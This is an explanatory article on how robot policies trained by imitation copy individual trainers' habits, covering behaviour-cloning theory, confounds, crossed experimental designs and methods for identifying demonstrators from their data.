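# Trainer-specific quirks in policies learned by imitation

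## What a trainer's quirk is and why imitation learning copies it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of people performing it. It is common in robotics because people can show a robot many things that they would struggle to write down as rules, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup. The recordings also include the personal habits of whoever made them, and the trained system may copy those habits along with the skill. A habit copied in this way is called a trainer-specific quirk.

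Suppose a robot arm has to lift a mug off a table and put it on a shelf. A person, the trainer, steers the arm with hand controllers. Many times a second, a computer stores what the arm's cameras and joint sensors registered and what command the trainer gave. One complete recording is a demonstration. At 20 steps a second, a 25-second demonstration supplies 500 pairs of situation and action.

Engineers use these pairs to produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action a in each observed situation s, written π(a|s). In practice the policy is nearly always a neural network. The simplest way to train it is behaviour cloning, which treats the trainer's action as the right answer and adjusts the network until it assigns that action a high probability. The engineers then let the policy control the arm on its own, in runs called rollouts. During a rollout the policy receives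 new observations as the robot moves, so it responds to the scene rather than replaying a stored sequence (Quartey 2026, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*). A trainer's habit can therefore appear with a mug or a table position that the trainer never encountered. The same method works with chess moves or video-game inputs in place of arm commands.

### Four tests for a quirk

Most manual tasks allow more than one good solution. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a cup that one can grasp by the handle or by the rim, and they list varying operator styles among the things that demonstrations may contain. A style counts as a quirk here if it passes four tests:

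1. Difference: in the same observed situation, the trainer's action probabilities differ from those of other trainers.
2. Equal success: the alternative that the others prefer accomplishes the task as often.
3. Recurrence: the difference comes back when the same trainer records again in other sessions.
4. Reproduction: a policy trained on that person's demonstrations shows the difference too.

Suppose trainer A lifts the mug by the handle 90% of the time and by the rim otherwise, while trainer B uses the handle only 20% of the time. Both get the mug onto the shelf in 95% of attempts, whichever grip they use. A month later, each trainer still uses the handle about as often as before. A policy trained on A's demonstrations lifts by the handle in about 90% of rollouts, and one trained on B's does so in about 20%. Each trainer's grip preference is a quirk by all four tests, but only relative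 to other trainers. If every available trainer favoured the handle as strongly as A does, the policy would still learn the preference, but comparing trainers would not reveal it.

Differences in skill fail the equal-success test. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used robomimic, a public set of simulated robot tasks whose makers labelled two trainers "Better" (experienced) and two "Worse" (inexperienced). In one task, Square, the arm places a square nut on a rod. In runs that reached the goal in a single sustained grasp, the Worse trainers took 1.74 times as long from grasp to success as the Better ones, and policies trained on their demonstrations took 1.95 times as long. The policies reproduced the slowness, but they also succeeded less often. With 100 demonstrations from each group and a limit of 25 seconds, the Worse-trained policies succeeded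 in 35% of episodes and the Better-trained ones in 55%. The trainers would also have differed under this limit, since 13 of the 100 Worse demonstrations ran past 25 seconds and none of the Better ones did.

Whether the slow manner counts as a style depends partly on the time limit. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds, the success rates on Square were 52% and 57%, close enough that someone unconcerned with speed might almost accept the slow manner as one. A longer limit helped much less on a second task, moving a can between bins. Equal success there took 1.88 times as many demonstrations from the Worse trainers at 25 seconds, and still 1.61 times as many at 100. A claim that one manner "succeeds as often" as another therefore needs a stated criterion, including a time limit, and it is safer to set that criterion before looking at what each trainer does.

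Differences in equipment can look even more like habits. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, asked people to move a simulated arm to a target two centimetres across and added delay to the controls. An extra 200 milliseconds raised the mean completion time from about 13 seconds to about 26. Delay leads people to overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then reverse. A trainer at a slow station will make these corrections in every demonstration, and a policy may well copy them. But the pattern fails the recurrence test if it stops when the trainer moves to a faster station, and it fails the difference test if a colleague at the slow station overshoots too. Both checks require trainers to swap stations during data collection.

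### Why copying is the default

Behaviour cloning reproduces habits because of the loss it minimises. For each recorded pair, the loss is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the trainer took. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

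Write π_A for trainer A's own action probabilities and π for the policy in training. In a given situation, the expected loss is the sum over actions of π_A(a|s) × [−log π(a|s)]. Adding and subtracting log π_A(a|s) inside the bracket splits this sum in two:

expected loss = Σ π_A(a|s) × [−log π_A(a|s)] + Σ π_A(a|s) × log[π_A(a|s) / π(a|s)]

The left-hand sum is the trainer's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable A is. It depends only on A, so adjusting the network cannot change it. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trainer's policy to the learned one, which is the average extra loss from predicting A's actions with the policy's probabilities instead of A's own. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise, so the loss reaches its minimum exactly where the policy acts as A does. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale,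 Cui and Sadigh, 2023) states this identity as an average over only the situations that the trainer visited.

For the mug, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Policy's share of handle lifts | Expected loss on A's demonstrations | Expected loss on B's demonstrations | Mugs that reach the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (A's share) | 0.33 | 1.86 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 95% |
| 20% (B's share) | 1.47 | 0.50 | 95% |

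All three policies are equally good at the task. On A's demonstrations the loss nevertheless differs more than fourfold between the best of them and the worst, and the best is the one with A's preference. (B's column bottoms out at a higher figure because B is less predictable than A.)

The formula treats the preference for the handle the same way as the skill of closing the fingers without knocking the mug over, because both appear in the data as records of which action followed which situation. Throwing out failed demonstrations does not help. Each grip fails 5% of the time, so the filter removes the same fraction of each and leaves their shares at 90% and 10%. Reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues contrast with imitation, trains on a reward for outcomes instead of on a person's actions. A reward for shelved mugs would not favor A's mix over B's, so it would also do little to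 remove A's habit from a policy that had already cloned it.

Policies copy even habits that make them perform worse. Maniformer trained policies on demonstrations that contained needless detours, and the policies kept about 90% of the extra path length. Execution was 29% slower when 80% of the demonstrations had detours. The policies kept only 45% of the extra jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that make a movement look shaky. This is probably because a detour takes much the same form each time, while a tremor varies between demonstrations and partly averages out. If so, policies are most likely to copy a trainer's regular habits.

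### When a habit fails to carry over

The identity describes the best possible policy, given unlimited demonstrations and a network able to represent the trainer. For a finite number of demonstrations, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the trainer's runs and the learned policy's runs. Hellinger distance is another measure of difference that is zero for a perfect match. If the trainer's policy is among the candidates the network can represent, the squared distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations halves the bound. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

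With few demonstrations, the policy can match the trainer poorly. Ten demonstrations from trainer A will contain no rim lift about 35% of the time, and a policy trained on such a set gets no evidence that A ever uses the rim. With fifty demonstrations, the chance of that drops to about half a percent. Small samples can also show a habit that isn't there. Someone with no preference between two grips will use the same one at least eight times in about one in nine sets of ten demonstrations, and the policy will copy a preference the person does not have. The recurrence test is largely meant to catch this.

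A network may also be too simple, or too smooth, to represent two alternatives. Many robot policies output a single action and train on squared error. When the demonstrations mix two grips, the average grip, between handle and rim, minimizes that error. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this on a surgical robot whose demonstrations showed two ways of grasping tissue. The averaging policy failed in every trial.

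Generative policies avoid forced averaging by turning random noise into an action, so different noise can yield different grips. Datres and colleagues proved that, under such a policy, at most 1 + c × L/Δ alternatives can each receive more than a given probability, where Δ is the distance between the alternatives, L is the most that the action can move per unit change in the noise, and c depends on the chosen probability. A very smooth policy has a small L, so its action cannot switch abruptly from handle to rim as the noise changes. It must either drop one of the grips or sometimes produce grips in between. One policy in their tissue experiment dropped one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a high success rate does not show that a policy kept the trainer's full repertoire.

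It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, sampled many actions from trained generative policies in situations picked for their ambiguity, such as a T-shaped block that the arm could push equally well by going left or right, and found a single cluster of actions each time. Replacing a random sample with the average of 64 samples barely hurt performance, with success at hanging up a tool falling from 80% to 76%. For the T-shaped block, there may have been hardly any less common choices to discard, since Datres and colleagues estimated that the demonstrations contain between 1.0 and 1.1 distinct choices per situation. The results therefore don't settle whether such policies routinely discard a trainer's less common choice. If the policies did lose the rarer grip on the mug, A's would always use the handle and B's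 would always use the rim. The probabilities would be wrong, and the two policies would differ more than the trainers do.

Copying also goes wrong when the trainer reacts to something missing from the policy's inputs. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the robot's initial view and had trainers pick it up with the nearer arm. When the trainers knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the resulting policies chose the correct arm 50% or 53% of the time, depending on the set-up, which is about chance. When the trainers first made the robot lean over and look, so that the recording showed where the block was, the policies chose correctly 100% of the time (30 trials per condition). *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) similarly reports that policies did substantially better when the person steering could see only the robot's camera stream.

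Suppose A uses the rim only when the handle is wet, and the camera cannot detect wetness. The best a policy can do is match how often A uses each grip without learning the rule behind the choice, so it will grasp wet handles nine times in ten. And if B happened to get more wet mugs, the two trainers might look different in the recordings even if they follow the same rule. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the demonstrator can perceive from those that nobody perceives. The policy can sometimes infer the factors the demonstrator perceives from the history of a run, for instance from how the trainer approached the mug. The factors nobody perceives only add noise to the demonstrations.

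Finally, training matches the trainer only in situations that the trainer visited. A small early error can carry the arm into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard name for this, covariate shift. Belkhale and colleagues bound the total drift by adding up the KL divergence at each step, weighted by the number of steps still to come. In a 500-step run, a mismatch at the start therefore counts fifty times as much as the same mismatch ten steps from the end.

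A trainer's habits also determine which situations the demonstrations rarely cover. A's demonstrations contain few examples of carrying a mug by the rim, so a policy trained on them will have little guidance if a slip leaves the mug hanging that way. The arm's next movement may look peculiar, but it has no counterpart in A's behaviour. The difference test cannot be run on it until somebody records what A and B would do from the same position.

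## Collecting demonstrations so that trainers can be compared

Two trainers rarely differ only in their habits. One may work at a different robot, sit lower, or have a month's more practice. Such differences, called confounds, can affect the demonstrations in ways that look like personal habits. Confounds are best dealt with before recording starts, because no later analysis can fully separate a trainer's effect from that of a workstation nobody else used.

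*TRIP-Bag* (Myers, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of robot arms that fits in a suitcase and that a person steers by moving two smaller arms. Ten people who had never steered a robot used it to crack a toy egg: the right arm lifts the egg, and the two arms then pull it apart. All ten worked in the same place with the same task settings, and each had a distinct zone in which the two arms met. Such a zone looks like a good candidate for a quirk, though one person's average meeting point moved when that person did the task in different places. Myers and colleagues attribute this largely to the height and placement of the equipment, which changed the person's posture.

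All ten people worked in the same location, so a change of room cannot explain why their zones differed. They did not repeat the task elsewhere, so it is unknown whether each person would keep a separate zone at another table height. They were also still learning, as each made only ten attempts at the egg and completion times fell over those attempts.

### What changes along with the trainer

| What differs | How it can pass for a quirk | What removes it |
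|---|---|---|
| Workstation | A badly calibrated joint adds the same error to every demonstration | Every trainer uses every robot |
| Camera view | The background gives away the trainer even if everyone acts alike | Identical cameras and backdrops, or rotation among them |
| Posture | A low seat shifts the place where the arms meet | Fixed seat and table heights, with a repeat at a second height |
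| Control device | Controls that need re-centring add pauses | Every trainer uses every device |
| Interface | Missing visual or touch cues make people grope for the target | The same display and feedback for everyone, or every version for everyone |
| Starting layouts | Someone who mostly gets mugs with the handle turned away uses the rim more | The same numbered layouts for everyone |
| Instructions | A supervisor who stresses caution produces slow trainers | One written procedure |
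| Practice | Beginners move one part of the robot at a time | Training before recording, and comparison at equal experience |
| Fatigue | Someone who always records late in a shift looks slow | Short sessions, breaks and a shuffled order |

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* shows how large some of these effects can be. Each joint of a robot arm has a zero position, and if the zeros of two robots differ, the same recorded angles stand for different physical poses. A policy failed in all 30 trials when the robot running it had different zeros from the robot that supplied its demonstrations. If trainer A records only on robot 1, trainer B records only on robot 2, and engineers run both policies on robot 1, B's policy may fumble for reasons that have nothing to do with B. Including some demonstrations from the robot that will run the policy helps. A policy trained on 25 aligned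 and 75 misaligned demonstrations succeeded in 66.7% of trials at a delicate handover, compared with 26.7% when all 100 were misaligned.

The control software also affects the forces recorded in a demonstration. When an experienced operator opened a door, the contact force peaked at 120.5 newtons with a controller that held its position stiffly and at 34.6 newtons with one that yielded to contact. Anyone comparing two trainers' force records without knowing the controller settings might mistake a difference in settings for a difference in how gently the trainers work.

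Visual confounds can mislead both observers and policies. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations recorded inside an enclosure to teach a robot to fold cardboard boxes, then collected corrections without the enclosure. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because it could exploit the difference in surroundings. If one trainer always works in front of the same wall, a policy trained on several people's data could likewise learn to associate that trainer's habits with the wall.

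Trainers improve a great deal with practice. The Maniformer team followed six operators whose output rose from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. In *SiMDex* (2026), the raw recordings were about twice the size of the set selected for quality, and the excluded recordings came largely from early sessions with more mistakes and interruptions. To reduce the effect of practice in a T-shirt-folding experiment, Allshire and colleagues kept only the later half of each trainer's demonstrations. This removes the clumsiest demonstrations but does not equalise practice, because a trainer who records 1,000 demonstrations has had more practice by the later half than one who records 200.

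Fatigue can also depend on the device. In the Maniformer team's tests, people worked for about 62 minutes at a flat screen before reporting discomfort, but about 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. A comparison of screen and headset in hour-long sessions would therefore partly measure differences in discomfort.

Allshire and colleagues collected ten extra hours of box folding under a stricter procedure, because different people's methods made the data hard for a policy to fit. But in a study of quirks, a rule that everyone must lift mugs by the handle would erase the very preference researchers want to study. It is better to fix the goal, time limit and safety rules in writing and let trainers choose their grip.

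### How far the interface shapes a demonstration

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), people tried to put a simulated mug into a box by moving their own hand, which a sensor tracked and a robot hand copied. Eighteen novices made 100 attempts each. Six saw the robot hand in its real shape and succeeded in 320 of their 600 attempts. Six saw only coloured points at its fingertips and joints, and succeeded in 352. Six saw the same points, but with only the thumb and index finger coloured, and succeeded in 441. Four experts, who saw the real shape, succeeded in 360 of 400.

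Some of the gap between the novice groups may come from differences between the people in them. Among the six people who saw the real shape, individual success rates had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, more than the 20 points between the best and worst group averages. The fingers moved and the wrist turned about 5–9% less when people saw points, but that difference was also within the spread between participants. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed each novice only one version so that learning on one would not carry over to the next. In this nested design, the people change whenever the interface does. The group results are reported without significance tests.

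They also trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, repeating this with five random selections. Some policies received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the hand's joint readings, and others received the positions of the points on the hand and of two points on the mug. Policies trained on the thumb-and-index group's demonstrations succeeded within 20 seconds in 46.3% of trials with the first kind of input, the lowest rate of the novice groups. With the second kind they reached 57.3%, the highest by one point. The ranking of the groups therefore depended on what the policy could observe. The ranking of single-trainer policies could change in the same way, so comparisons between them should use the same inputs and, if resources allow, be repeated with a second kind of input.

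In a crossed design, every person works under every condition. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) used one in *The Missing Touch* to study touch. Participants steered a robot finger they could not see and always felt the overall force on it. A pad of 32 small inflatable domes under their own fingertip could also reproduce the pattern of contact. The pad had four settings: off, all domes together, each half separately, and each dome separately. Twelve people pressed one of two buttons a centimetre apart, and ten others rolled a peg. Everyone did 12 trials at each setting in random order, which spreads any carry-over from earlier trials across the settings.

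With the pad off, participants in the button task developed what the researchers call "idiosyncratic strategies", such as pressing at various points until the right button clicked. A study that used only this setting might have listed them as trainer quirks. With all 32 domes working separately, the same people overshot and reversed less. They took 46% less time on average, and their movements differed 77% less from the ones they had made with a bare finger strapped to the robot. In the peg task, the reductions were 33% and 28%.

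Movements also varied less across the pooled trials of all participants. This does not show that people's typical movements became more alike, because the distance between two people's trials includes each person's own trial-to-trial variation. A test for convergence would have to compare the distances between different people's trials with the distances between trials by the same person.

The effect of touch carried over to policies. Kota and colleagues trained one policy on peg-rolling demonstrations made with the pad off and another on demonstrations made with separate domes. The separate-dome policy needed 13 attempts to reach 12 successes, compared with 19 for the pad-off policy, and was 29% faster. The same eight people supplied both sets of demonstrations, so the gap cannot be explained by different demonstrators. However, only one policy was trained per setting, so some of the gap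 could be luck in training.

### A crossed design for four trainers

Comparing trainers requires each of them to demonstrate every combination of the other factors that might matter. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) reports a small example in which eight people each taught a robot by three control methods in seven task variants, giving 168 demonstrations. Participants typically recorded each combination once, but the recurrence test requires repeats on other days.

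Suppose four trainers each lift a mug from 20 starting layouts on two robots on three days. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 480 demonstrations, or 120 per trainer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Mark the 20 layouts on a numbered mat, so that the mug's position and the direction of its handle are the same for everyone.
2. Give all trainers the same written instructions, and let them practise until they reach a set success rate.
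3. Each day, have half the trainers start on robot 1 and half on robot 2, and reverse the order the next day. Shuffle the layouts every time.
4. Keep every attempt, including failures.
5. Decide before looking at the data which days and layouts to hold back for testing.

Each demonstration takes 25 seconds, so a trainer's 40 daily demonstrations take about 17 minutes, plus the time to reset the mug. The table gives invented counts of lifts by the handle.

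| Trainer | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Both robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 of 60 (95%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 90% |
| B | 15 of 60 (25%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 20% |
| C | 36 of 60 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 55% |
| D | 33 of 60 (55%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | 50% |
| All | 141 of 240 (59%) | 117 of 240 (49%) | 54% |

The entries in each column differ only by trainer, since each of A's 120 demonstrations has a matching one from B with the same robot, day and layout. A and B differ by 70 points in handle use on both robots. Comparing entries across a row shows the effect of the robot, because the person, days and layouts stay the same. Everyone uses the handle 10 points less on robot 2, perhaps because its gripper is wider.

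C and D show what goes wrong without crossing. If C had made all 120 of their demonstrations on robot 1 and D all 120 of theirs on robot 2, at the rates in the table, their shares would have been 60% and 45%. That gap is more than twice its standard error of about 6 points, so it would probably look like a real difference between the two people. But 10 of the 15 points come from the robot, and the remaining 5 are less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

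The difference between two trainers may vary from one robot to the other. If A used the handle 95% of the time on robot 1 and 20% on robot 2, while B used it about 20% of the time on both, the preference would be specific to A working with robot 1. Averaging over the two robots would hide this.

Gaps between trainers should also be compared day by day, because an average can hide the fact that a habit did not last. A and B's overall gap of 70 points could come from daily gaps of 72.5, 67.5 and 70, which would pass the recurrence test. It could also come from gaps of 100, 100 and 10, which would mean that something changed on the third day. However many mugs the trainers lifted, the study has only three observations of each gap for checking whether it recurs.

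Holding back one day and four layouts gives three different tests for any model trained on the rest:

| Days | Layouts | Demonstrations | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1–16 | 256 | Training |
| 1 and 2 | 17–20 | 64 | Testing on new layouts |
| 3 | 1–16 | 128 | Testing on a new day |
| 3 | 17–20 | 32 | Testing on both |

A model that predicts each trainer well on new layouts but poorly on the new day may have learned details specific to the training days, such as the light or where a trainer sat. A random split of the 480 demonstrations would not reveal this, because both the training and test sets would include demonstrations from every session.

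### What to record

Each demonstration needs a coded trainer label, the date and time, and identifiers for the individual robot, control device and camera. It also needs the layout number, the instruction and software versions, and the outcome. If the records include practice sessions, researchers can use the timestamps to work out each trainer's practice and time on shift.

The record of a demonstration needs to identify the individual robot arm as well as its model, because two arms of the same model can be calibrated differently. The sample record in *Open TeleDex* (2025), a system for steering robot hands, lists the session, the types of arm, hand and camera, and the control rate of 25 steps a second, but not the trainer. A session number can sometimes identify the trainer, but demonstrations from the same session also share a day and a set-up, whose effects could be mistaken for the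 trainer's.

Failures matter because the equal-success test depends on them. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, novices who saw the robot hand's real shape failed in 280 of 600 attempts, and a dataset of only successes would omit these failures. Suppose a trainer grasps a mug by the rim, drops it, and records again using the handle. If the dataset keeps only the second attempt, the trainer appears to prefer the handle, and nobody can tell that the rim worked less well.

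### Working with demonstrations that already exist

Most existing datasets do not have a crossed design, but parts of them may come close. Counting the demonstrations for each combination of trainer, robot, date and task is a useful start. Where two trainers did the same task on the same robot in the same weeks, one can compare them directly. Where they never shared a robot, a third person who used both may allow an indirect comparison. In the example above, A on robot 1 and B on robot 2 differ by 80 points. C's share falls by 10 points between the robots, so subtracting 10 gives an estimated difference of 70 points between A and B. This assumes that the change of robot affects everyone equally, which is doubtful for anything that depends on posture.

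If trainer A used only robot 1 and trainer B used only robot 2, one can claim only that A on robot 1 differs from B on robot 2. Cropping out the background or reducing all images to the same resolution can remove visual clues, but not differences in movement caused by the equipment. It may be cheaper to bring both trainers back. If each repeats 20 layouts on both robots, the 80 new demonstrations form a small crossed study, and one can then check whether any difference it finds was already present in the older data.

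ABC-130K, a dataset that Allshire and colleagues released, shows how much good records can help. It contains 134,806 demonstrations of 195 tasks, totalling 3,553 hours, with anonymised trainer labels and collection times. The team also used the labels to build a policy that takes the trainer's identity as an input. According to the dataset's page, XDOF's *ABC-130k*, each demonstration has a camera calibration record, and the two types of station produce images of 640 × 480 and 1920 × 1200 pixels. Anyone can therefore check whether a given trainer recorded demonstrations at only one type of station.

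In the T-shirt-folding data, one trainer contributed 1,183 demonstrations averaging 59 seconds, and another contributed 226 averaging 205 seconds. The second trainer may have been slower only because they had less practice. To check this, one could use the timestamps to compare their 226 demonstrations with the faster trainer's first 226, and then narrow the comparison to the same type of station and similar dates. Starting layouts are harder to match because the shirts do not start from numbered positions, so one would have to pair demonstrations by their opening images. Even if the speed gap remained after this matching, it might not be a quirk, because the slower trainer's folds were also of lower quality and the pair may therefore fail the equal-success test.

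## Testing whether demonstrations reveal who gave them

If two trainers' demonstrations followed the same statistical distribution, policies trained on them would differ only by chance, because of which demonstrations were sampled and the random numbers used in training. It therefore makes sense to test whether demonstrations differ by trainer before training a separate policy on each trainer's demonstrations. The test needs the recordings and a computer but no time on the robot.

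Researchers usually hide the trainer's name and measure how often a program can recover it. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "behavioural stylometry" for this task of identifying a person from their decisions alone.

### Classifiers trained on labelled demonstrations

When every demonstration has a trainer label, the simplest tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to label new ones. In the crossed study of four trainers lifting mugs, the classifier would learn from the 256 training demonstrations and then predict the trainer of each held-back demonstration. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The hardest test uses the demonstrations with both a new day and new layouts, but there are only 32 of them, so the score from guessing has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. A classifier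 that got 11 of the 32 right (34%) could easily have done so by chance.

In *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a classifier to detect when an intruder takes over a remote-controlled robot. Ten people used a hand controller with force feedback to move a virtual ring from peg to peg. Each practised 10 to 15 times and then recorded five runs. Sixty times a second, the computer stored the ring's position and orientation and the force the person applied.

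The team divided the task into three gestures (carrying the ring, inserting it and pulling it out) and fitted a hidden Markov model to each person's version of each gesture. This type of model treats a movement as a series of unobserved stages, each with its own typical measurements and its own probability of moving to the next. To identify the operator in a stretch of new data, the program calculates how probable the data is under each person's models and picks the person with the highest probability.

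| Task | People | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from 1 second | Accuracy from 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual ring | 10 | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Suturing | 7 | 14% | 93% | 95% |
| Needle passing | 2 | 50% | 92% | 91% |
| Knot tying | 5 | 20% | 81% | 85% |

The three surgical tasks come from JIGSAWS, a public dataset that *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) describes as recordings of eight surgeons working on a training model with a da Vinci surgical robot. The accuracies are high for so little data, but they do not show that the differences between people last. Yan and colleagues tested each run with models trained on the same person's other runs, and in the ring task all of a person's runs came from one day, so details of that day could have helped the classifier. The ring figures also rest on only 50 runs, even though overlapping windows turn these into thousands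 of test cases.

Yan and colleagues suggest that practised operators are easier to recognise because they have settled into a pattern, but the evidence is thin. The surgeons were easier to identify than the ring-movers, but they also did different tasks on different equipment, and there were fewer of them to tell apart. Among the surgeons, the program correctly attributed an average of 93.5% of an expert's five-second windows and 90.0% of a non-expert's. With one-second windows there was almost no difference (88.5% and 88.7%). According to *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017), JIGSAWS includes only two surgeons with more than 100 hours of robotic experience, so the comparison can hardly separate the effect of practice from the peculiarities of two people.

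Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, report learning "motion fingerprints" from the same surgical recordings, but their privacy test does not identify anyone from movement. They gave a gesture-predicting model a list of numbers for each surgeon, in some versions computed from text stating the surgeon's ID and skill score. They then tested whether a second program could distinguish these lists from synthetic ones. It did so almost perfectly for the lists computed from text, but this does not show that the surgeons move differently.

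A much larger study, of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, does show how the time between matches affects recognition. Zhang (2026), in *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces*, trained a model to judge whether two match recordings came from the same player, and tested it on players absent from its training data. AUC is the probability that the model scores a same-player pair higher than a different-player pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Among amateurs, AUC was 0.985 for matches on the same day, 0.944 for those up to a week apart and 0.885 for those one to three months apart. It was also higher for matches on the same map (0.951) than on different maps (0.914). A test confined to one day or one map would therefore overstate how well a model recognises people in general.

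Most of the identifying information came from small movements, such as how players correct their aim and slow down before firing. Removing these features lowered AUC from 0.916 to 0.738, while removing tactical and buying habits barely changed it. Results such as kills and damage alone gave an AUC of only 0.572. But aiming also depends on the mouse and its settings. Zhang warns that changes in either may affect the scores, and if a player keeps the same mouse for months, its effects will be present in the data from every held-out day.

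### Recognising chess players from their games

An ordinary classifier needs retraining whenever a new person joins. McIlroy-Young and colleagues avoided this for chess by learning an embedding, a way of turning games into lists of numbers so that games by the same person get similar lists. It represents a player in three steps:

1. For each of the player's moves, a network takes the board before and after the move and produces 320 numbers.
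2. A transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence at once, combines the moves of one game into 512 numbers.
3. Averaging these lists over many games gives the player's vector.

The training data were 63.7 million games by 16,181 amateurs on the website Lichess. Training moved each game's vector closer to the average vector of the same player's other games and away from other players' averages. To identify an unknown player, the program computes a vector from 100 of their games and picks the candidate whose vector, computed from 100 other games, points in the most similar direction.

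With 2,844 candidates, the method identified 98% of players it had never trained on. Using only the moves from move 15 onwards, it still identified 86%, compared with 0.04% for guessing. Accuracy levelled off at around 50 games per player. Differences in skill do not seem to explain the result, since the method also identified 92.5% of players in a pool of 522 whose ratings were all within 100 points of each other. With 41,184 candidates, accuracy fell to 54%.

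The model trained on amateurs' games transferred only partly to much stronger players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues collected games by people on the leaderboards of two chess sites, including the world champion. Given only the moves from move 15 onwards, the model identified 31% of 408 such players among 2,157 candidates. This was far better than guessing, and better than a simple comparison of five moves per game, which identified 4%. With complete games, the simple comparison used the opening moves and did better than the model, identifying 65% of the players compared with 55%.

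### Fitting a code to each demonstration without labels

*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) proposes Behavioral INR, a method for collections of demonstrations that have no trainer labels. A shared network predicts actions from situations, and each demonstration (called an episode in the paper) has its own code of 64 adjustable numbers. The code changes how the network responds to a given situation by scaling and shifting values inside it.

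Training adjusts the codes and the shared network together to predict the recorded actions. For a new demonstration, the researchers freeze the network and adjust only the code, in 40 small steps, to make the predictions fit that demonstration as closely as possible. Two demonstrations that reflect the same way of responding should end up with similar codes, even if their situations differ. The method assumes that a person responds in one consistent way throughout a demonstration.

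Labels are used afterwards, to test whether a simple classifier can identify the person from the code. Kang and Narasimhan did this for Formula One drivers, chess players and the people who recorded DROID, a large public set of robot demonstrations. They also tested under shifted conditions. For the racing shift shown below, they trained the network on the Monaco circuit and tested it on other circuits.

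| Data | Behavioral INR, no shift | Best of three alternatives, no shift | Behavioral INR, shifted | Best of three alternatives, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drivers | 27.4% | 24.0% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| DROID demonstrators | 62.2% | 70.0% | 44.4% | 60.0% |
| Chess players | 37.4% | 76.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |

There were 21 drivers, so guessing would be right 4.8% of the time. No method did noticeably better than that when trained only on Monaco and tested on other circuits. Behavioral INR reached 19% when trained on other circuits and tested on Monaco. The circuit was also easier to identify from the codes than the driver was.

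The DROID result is weak evidence for or against the idea that robot demonstrations reveal who gave them. Kang and Narasimhan do not state how many demonstrators the test included, and an accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing with two people but impressive with twenty. Several published accuracies are exactly 50%, 75% or 100%, which suggests very few people or very few test cases. Two tables also report different accuracies for the same shifted test. One gives Behavioral INR 50% and a rival method 100%, while the other gives them 67% and 50%.

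Behavioral INR did best with artificial policies controlling a simulated hopping robot. In the longest runs, it identified the policy every time under one kind of shift, while the alternatives were right 50–76% of the time. The method can evidently work when the policies are distinct enough and there is plenty of data, but this has not yet been shown for people.

### Telling choices apart from circumstances

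A classifier can identify trainers correctly from p(s), how often each situation occurs in a trainer's demonstrations, or from p(a), how often each action occurs overall. It can do this without learning anything about π(a|s), how a trainer chooses actions in a given situation.

Only a difference in π(a|s) can be a quirk. The overall action frequency mixes the other two, since p(a) is the sum over situations of p(s) × π(a|s). For a single recorded step, and equal amounts of data from two trainers E and F, the evidence about who acted splits as follows:

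log [P(E|s,a) / P(F|s,a)] = log [p_E(s) / p_F(s)] + log [π_E(a|s) / π_F(a|s)]

The p(s) term measures how much the situation reveals about who gave the demonstration, and the π term measures how much the choice of action adds. If E and F follow the same rule, the π term is zero, and including the action doesn't help a classifier that already has the situation as input.

Suppose a mug can start on the left or the right of the table. Trainers E and F follow the same rule but got different starting positions. Trainers G and H got the same mix of starting positions but have opposite preferences.

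| | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs that start on the left | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Handle use when the mug is on the left | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Handle use when the mug is on the right | 20% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Handle use overall | 76% | 34% | 60% | 60% |

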